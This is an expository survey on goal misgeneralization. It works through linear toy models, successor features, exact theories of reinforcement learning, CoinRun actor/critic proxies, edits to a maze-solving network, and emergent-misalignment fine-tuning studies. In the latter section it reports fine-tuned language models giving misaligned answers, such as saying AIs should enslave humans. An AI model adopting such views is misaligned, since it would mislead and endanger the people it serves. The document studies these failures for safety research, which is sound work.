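Each step closes a fraction a + b of the distance to a destination between the coin and the edge. The edge's share of that destination is b/(a + b). In training the coin is always at the edge, so the data can determine a + b but not the ratio of a to b. If the edge signal is three times as large as the coin signal, a ridge penalty gives the edge a 90% share, the same split as in the regression with perfectly correlated features.

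The next table compares a slow runner, which covers half the distance to its destination in the time available, with a fast one, which covers 90%. Over ten steps, the slow runner covers about 7% of the remaining distance per step and the fast one about 21%. Coin and edge positions both have variance 1, and after the shift they are independent.

| Situation | Squared distance from coin, slow runner | Squared distance from coin, fast runner |
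|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| After the shift, edge share 10% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| After the shift, edge share 90% | 1.11 | 1.48 |

Speed helps in training. After the shift, it still helps if the runner heads mostly for the coin, but it takes the runner further from the coin on average if the runner heads mostly for the edge. Skill and aim now interact as they do in the planner with a biased scoring module, although the runner has only two weights.

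Neither weight is a goal component, because changing either one alters both the speed and the destination. But an engineer could rewrite the same rule as speed × (destination − position), with the destination calculated in a separate module. The runner would then have a goal component and behave exactly as before, so the asymmetry in its behaviour cannot depend on whether it has one. A separate component would still make the goal easier to find and correct.

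Shah and colleagues' quick-tuning definition requires retunability, which is harder to establish. If we retrain the two-output model (k = 1, ridge penalty 100) on levels where coin and edge are independent, and penalize departures from its old weights, then to a first approximation it needs about 104 examples to bring the direction error down to 0.2, while a new model needs about 124. The earlier training barely helps, so the model has a capability failure under that definition.

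The conclusion changes if the skill takes many examples to learn. Suppose that coin and edge coincide in every training level, and that obstacle height has a standard deviation of only 0.3, with the jump target rescaled to match. After 10,000 examples, the jump error is 0.01, and the direction error goes from almost 0 in training to 1.62 after the shift. Retraining then takes about 800 examples to bring both errors to 0.01 or below, while a new model needs 10,000, nearly all of them for jumping. Because the system as a whole can now be retrained quickly, a plain linear map arguably meets the definition of goal misgeneralization. But learning direction alone from scratch would still take only about 900 examples, close to the 800 needed for retraining, so the conclusion depends on whether the task is defined as finding the coin or as finding it and jumping the obstacles on the way.

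The linear examples mostly lack coherence across different situations. The runner reaches the same destination from any starting point and returns if something pushes it away. But two numbers describe its rule completely, and describing its goal also takes two, a speed and a destination share. Describing a system by its goal is most useful when one goal predicts many actions that a fixed rule would have to list separately. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* links this to earlier proposals that goal-directed systems should adapt well to unfamiliar settings. In a maze, reaching a corner sometimes requires turning away from it, but the runner's rule would take it straight into the nearest wall. Kernel regression on richer features could in principle learn when to turn away, but the exact formulas predict its average error on a given set of positions, while a maze-runner's own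 moves determine which positions it meets.

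## Models with an explicit goal, and what is found inside trained networks

Designers give some models of agents a separate goal component. These models show what a goal failure looks like when every part of the system is visible, and they suggest what to look for in trained networks, which are not designed with one.

### A value function in two parts

In reinforcement learning, the value of an action is the total reward that an agent can expect after taking it, usually with later rewards discounted. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2017), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, split this quantity into two parts. They assume that reward is a weighted sum of features of the agent's situation, with weights w. Then

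value of an action = ψ · w,

where ψ, the action's successor features, lists how much of each feature the agent can expect in future, after discounting. The list ψ depends on how the environment responds and on how the agent will behave later. The reward vector w holds what each feature is worth.

In an invented example, three positions lie in a row, with a coin on the left, the agent in the middle and the edge of the level on the right. Each move goes in the intended direction 90% of the time and in the opposite direction otherwise, and the episode ends when the agent reaches the coin or the edge. The first feature is 1 if the agent reaches the coin, and the second is 1 if it reaches the edge. With a discount of 0.9, the successor features are (0.81, 0.09) for moving left and (0.09, 0.81) for moving right. The true reward vector is (1, 0).

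| What is wrong | Agent moves | Value it expects | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Left | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Reward vector is (0, 1) | Right | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Controls have been reversed since training | Left | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The two faulty agents usually end up at the edge and get the same return, so an engineer would have to read ψ and w to distinguish them. The agent with the wrong reward vector predicts the results of its moves correctly, and changing two numbers repairs it. The other has the right reward vector but has to relearn what its moves do. The wrong reward vector would do more harm if the agent had better control. If moves succeeded 99% of the time, the true value of going right would fall from 0.09 to 0.009.

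A perfect proxy produces this error in w. If the coin is always at the edge in training, the two features always appear together, and any weights that give the pair a total value of 1 fit the rewards. If the edge signal is three times as strong and a ridge penalty chooses the weights, the edge gets 90% of the credit, as it did with the runner. Once the coin and edge separate, the agent values going right at 0.74 and going left at 0.16. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compares goal misgeneralization to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a misleading cue, except that the shortcut is a reward function rather than a policy. The reward vector in this example is such a shortcut.

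The separation is less clean in longer tasks because successor features predict the future under a particular policy, which was trained on the old reward. Combining them with a new w gives the value of that old policy under the new goal, which may be far below the best achievable value. The successor features may also be inaccurate for states the agent never visited while pursuing the old goal.

An explicit goal component can also fail by setting targets that are impossible to reach. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studies planning agents that generate their own intermediate targets, and finds that most of these agents pursued impossible ones. Adding a learned evaluator that rejects infeasible targets substantially improved several kinds of planner, without changing what the task rewards.

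### What exact theories of reinforcement learning calculate

Theorists have solved some models of reinforcement learning about as fully as kernel regression. Bordelon, Masset and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that learns to predict value while its policy stays fixed. The method, temporal-difference learning, adjusts each prediction towards the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next state. Predicted value is a linear function of fixed features. With unlimited data at each step, the learned weights converge to

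(Σ − γΣ₊)⁻¹ Σ w_R,

where γ is the discount factor, w_R holds the reward weights, Σ records how the features covary within a time step, and Σ₊ records how they covary with the features one step later.

This expression has the same two parts as successor features. Everything before w_R depends on the features and on how the agent moves through the environment, and w_R depends only on the reward. But the learner stores only their product, so an engineer would need to know Σ and Σ₊ to recover the implied reward from the learned weights. Although w_R appears in the expression, a linear value learner therefore has no separate goal component that anyone could replace.

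Bordelon and colleagues derive the average error in predicted value after each training step, treating the features as Gaussian. The theory matched simulations in a two-dimensional grid world. It also predicts that the error will plateau, unlike in ordinary regression, because the learner trains on its own noisy predictions. The height of the plateau is proportional to the learning rate and the square of the discount factor, and inversely proportional to the number of episodes per step. Plateaus in experiments on a standard car-on-a-hill task scaled with learning rate and batch size in this way.

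*The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) models actions as a series of yes-or-no choices made by a student. Each choice is the sign of a weighted sum of the student's inputs. A teacher with different weights defines the correct choices, which the student never sees. In the basic version, the student receives a reward only if all its choices in an episode were right. When the inputs have many dimensions, two equations describe the whole course of learning, and they agreed with simulations that had 900 dimensions and 12 choices per episode.

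In *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) solve a model closer to navigation. An agent sees features that determine a target's path, then commits to a whole sequence of movements. Its loss penalizes effort, with weight α/T, and the squared distance between its final position and the target's, with weight g. In the simplest version, the agent learns where to finish at a rate proportional to α/T + g and the rest of its path at a rate proportional to α/T. It therefore learns its destination before it learns to smooth its route. If g is nine times α/T, it learns the destination ten times as fast.

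All three papers study learning and performance on one distribution, and none derives the effect of a shift that separates the reward from a proxy. But their equations allow such shifts, and the next two calculations are inferences from those equations.

Suppose the RL perceptron's teacher chooses by the sign of the coin's position, and a student chooses by the sign of the edge's position. If the two positions are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.99, the student agrees with the teacher on 95.5% of choices and gets all 12 choices in an episode right 57.5% of the time. Without the correlation, it gets all 12 right in one of every 4,096 episodes on average. If the teacher chose by the edge's position instead, the same student would get every choice right in both cases.

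The pursuit model adds a skill, moving efficiently, that the agent could keep or lose when the correlation between features disappears. The features are again the coin and edge from the two-feature regression, with a correlation of 0.99, and the coin is the target. If effort matters little and the agent starts with all its weights at zero, it learns the features' joint movement long before their separation, as in that regression. When it has learned only the joint movement, its mean squared distance from the coin is 0.016 in training and 1.61 after the correlation disappears, compared with 1 for an agent that never moves. It still travels in a straight line at constant speed, the most efficient way to move in this model, so a solvable agent with linear weights can keep its skill and go to the wrong place.

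None of these agents has to deal with the consequences of its own actions the way a maze-runner does. In the first model the policy stays fixed, in the second the student's choices don't affect what it sees next, and the pursuing agent plans its whole route in advance. Bordelon and colleagues acknowledge the fixed policy as a limitation, and Vastola and Rajan call feedback a major problem for theories of learning.

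*Theory of learning of high-dimensional controlled non-linear dynamical systems (I)* (2026) develops methods for cases where learning changes the controls of a system with its own complex dynamics. *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (2025) derives the limiting dynamics of a linearised two-layer policy as training proceeds.

### What an agent's choices among goals reveal

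The successor-feature agent's knowledge of its environment is a list that we can inspect. Most agents have no such list, but a theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to extract their knowledge from their behaviour if they can pursue many goals. The theorem applies to an agent that receives a goal as input and chooses its actions accordingly. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent need not be optimal, but its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible for every goal of this kind.

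The researchers then prove that the agent's policy determines the probability P of each transition in the environment to within

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

An agent that does half as well as possible on goals with 101 steps therefore reveals a transition probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. With 10,001 steps, the margin is 0.01. The margin is larger relative to the probability when the transition is rare. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the first agent's margin is 0.02, twice the probability itself.

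The proof works by offering the agent choices between two incompatible goals. For instance, to find out how often pressing a lever opens a door, one could ask the agent to press it 100 times and bet beforehand on whether the door will open more than 30 times. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome, so raising the threshold until the agent changes its bet gives an estimate of the probability.

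In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as agents learned to handle longer goals. The agents did not meet the theorem's conditions, since each failed completely on some goals, but a low average failure rate was enough for this result.

This method does not work on an agent trained for a single goal, because there is no goal input to vary. An agent that always runs right is optimal in every environment where running right reaches the coin, whatever would happen if it turned back, so its policy does not show which of these environments it is in. Richens and colleagues note that fully determining the transitions requires policies for several goals. They also prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is optimal for every one-step goal but need not plan further ahead.

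Even a general agent might know nothing useful about levels where the coin has moved. The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. If the coin never leaves the edge in the training environment, the agent cannot reach levels with the coin elsewhere, so the theorem does not apply to them. The paper also describes a case where two variables change together and one causes the other. An agent can be optimal for every goal in that environment without knowing which variable is the cause, but it needs to know this to adapt when the environment changes. Adapting to new environments therefore requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

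The theorem also does not show where goals come from. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the world, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model, and Richens and colleagues derive a model from a policy and its goals. They assume an agent whose goal can be replaced, so their result is not evidence that training on one reward would produce an agent with a replaceable goal.

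### An actor and a critic with different proxies

The CoinRun agents had two trained outputs, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues tested whether the two outputs misgeneralize in the same way, as they should if the network contained one goal that controlled everything.

Across 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin, the critic's value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of which pixels most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

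They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values when the agent was just in front of the wall, where the coin had always been in training. An actor aiming for that spot would have stopped there or come back after passing through the wall. But all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The researchers say the actor learned an unreliable proxy of the critic's own unreliable proxy.

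This is good evidence against a single shared goal in these networks, but weaker evidence that the critic has a goal of its own. A critic estimates value, which depends on both what is rewarding and what is likely to happen next, so either could explain a high estimate near the wall. The critic had also never seen the far side of an end wall, so its estimates there are extrapolations. Only the actor chooses moves in deployment, so an engineer who inferred the goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

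### Editing a maze-solver

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for goals inside one of the cheese-seeking networks. They found eleven channels that tracked the position of the cheese. A channel is a set of internal units that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. By changing the activity in these channels, they could send the mouse towards a place they had chosen, and it still found its way through the maze.

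This comes closer to a goal component than anything in the regression models, but the control was only partial. The network pursued several goals depending on context, including its earlier one of reaching the top right corner, and it represented the cheese's position redundantly in many places. It is also unclear what the edit changed. Moving the signal for "cheese here" might give the mouse a new goal, or it might leave the goal alone and give the mouse a false belief about where the cheese is. These are two of the descriptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be compatible with any one policy. An edit that made the mouse seek something else while it still tracked the cheese correctly would distinguish the two.

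Brown and Young study the same question through training history. When the goals in the two training stages shared a feature, such as a cross shape, their maze agents valued that feature more strongly afterwards. The second goal's other feature gained much less value than it would have if the goals had shared nothing. Reversing the order of the stages could change the agents' final preferences considerably.

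Their linear model explains why. In the earlier illustration, where shape counts for more than colour, training on a red cross gives 0.8 of the full value to the cross shape and 0.2 to red. A black cross then starts the second stage at 0.8, which is 0.2 short of the full value. Black gets a fifth of that 0.2, or 0.04. If the agent had trained on black crosses from the beginning, black would have received 0.2. What an agent comes to value can thus depend on what it already valued, even in a model whose only representation of a goal is ten numbers.

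### Narrow training, broad changes

Companies also train language models in stages, some of which are meant to shape the model's values. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions, saying, for example, that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave almost no such answers. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. The flawed code was the same, so the change must have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant.

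*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) separated misalignment from incoherence more cleanly than earlier work by training models on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent, compared with 67% for earlier open models trained on insecure code. The effect appeared even in models with only half a billion parameters. However, coherence was judged by another language model, and this does not test whether the models could still reason or program as well as before.

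A second paper by the same team, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), examines how many internal directions account for the change. The researchers altered a 14-billion-parameter model with nine rank-1 adapters, each of which reads one direction in the model's internal activity and writes to another. Six of the nine contributed to general misalignment, and two mainly affected the subject of the training data. The team also extracted a single "misalignment direction" from one fine-tuned model. Removing it suppressed the bad answers in other versions of the model trained on different data with larger adapters.

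Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found something similar at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. An internal feature associated with toxic characters in the pretraining text controlled emergent misalignment most strongly. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. Under the quick-tuning definition of Shah and colleagues, this fast recovery suggests that the model had kept the capability to behave well.

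These experiments are the best evidence so far that something like a disposition can change in a language model while much of the rest stays the same, but they don't establish that the disposition is a goal. A model that gives sinister answers to one question in five and ordinary answers to the rest is not steadily pursuing anything, and in most of the tests the model was asked for opinions or advice instead of being given a task with obstacles. The shared direction was also found only in fine-tuned versions of one model, and may not exist in the same form in a model with different pretraining.

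The cause also differs from that of goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun the reward was correct but the training levels left the goal ambiguous, whereas here the researchers rewarded bad behaviour on purpose, and it spread further than expected. Brown and Young cite such findings as examples of what can go wrong in multi-stage training, and say that the field still cannot predict how such behaviours arise.

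### Which results need learned features

A fixed-kernel theory could reproduce some of these findings. The answers below are inferences, since nobody has fitted such a theory to these networks.

| Finding | Could fixed features produce it? |
|---|---|
| Actor and critic follow different proxies | Yes: two outputs with different targets can weight the same features differently |
| An old goal limits what a new one adds | Yes: Brown and Young's linear model already does this |
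| Narrow fine-tuning has broad effects | Possibly, if pretraining has supplied a feature common to many kinds of bad behaviour |
| A few channels track the cheese | Only in part: the theory can say how much weight they get, but not how they formed |

There is some evidence that language models stay close to the lazy regime during fine-tuning. Suppose that training on insecure code can act through a direction specific to code or through one shared by all harmful behaviour. Suppose also that the shared direction affects the answers three times as strongly. Every training example involves code, so the data fit both equally well. By the same arithmetic as for the runner, gradient descent starting from no change would then produce 90% of the new behaviour through the shared direction.

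*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) supports this account. The team could confine a model's bad advice to medicine only by penalising changes in its behaviour on other subjects. The general solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one for a given size of change to the weights.

A fixed-kernel theory cannot explain why the shared direction existed, because the direction formed during pretraining, when the features were changing. Simon and colleagues list as an open problem whether any general class of solvable models can combine nonlinear learning in the weights with nonlinear functions of the data, and whether such models would be useful for reinforcement learning.

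### What theorists claim for their theories

Simon and colleagues are optimistic about theory in general but cautious about applying it to goals. They want a "mechanics" of learning that predicts coarse averages from first principles, partly to give AI safety work rigorous foundations. But they distinguish three levels of studying a network, which they compare to physics, biology and psychology. They place a model's capabilities, personality and goals at the psychology level, and their own theory at the level farthest from it.

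Simon and colleagues expect mechanistic interpretability, which identifies the features and circuits inside trained networks and corresponds to biology in their scheme, to connect the two. A theory of training could help test interpretability researchers' assumptions, for example that a concept corresponds to a direction in a network's activity, or that a function is confined to a few components. Both assumptions matter to the experiments on mazes and misalignment. They also want a precise definition of a "feature", which the field still lacks.

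In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that designers should write many separate requirements rather than try to express everything they want in one training objective. Each requirement has its own measure of loss, its own distribution of situations and a threshold for acceptable performance. A driving system might have one requirement for imitating people on ordinary roads and another for avoiding collisions in rare hazards. Better imitation beyond the first threshold cannot make up for failing the second requirement. Alignment then becomes a question of generalization, namely whether a system that meets the requirements used in training also meets others that it has not encountered.

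This addresses a weakness of average error, which can be low even when a system fails in rare cases. If the losses lie between 0 and 1, evaluators can also estimate the gap between training requirements and the whole population of requirements to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, by sampling 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 examples in total. This guarantee holds whatever the system's internal structure, so it does not require a goal component. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say they have not solved how to choose requirements that capture what people want, or how to know when a system will generalize to new requirements.

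Their measure is still an average, but over requirements. Suppose that 1% of the population of requirements concerns coins away from the edge, and that an agent fails all of these completely and meets all the others. The failures add at most 0.01 to its overall score, which is too little to notice with a margin of 0.1. Reducing the margin to 0.005 requires about 1.4 million sampled requirements in the simplest version of the method. Designers can avoid this by giving rare cases more weight, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest for road hazards, but only if someone has anticipated that the coin might be moved.
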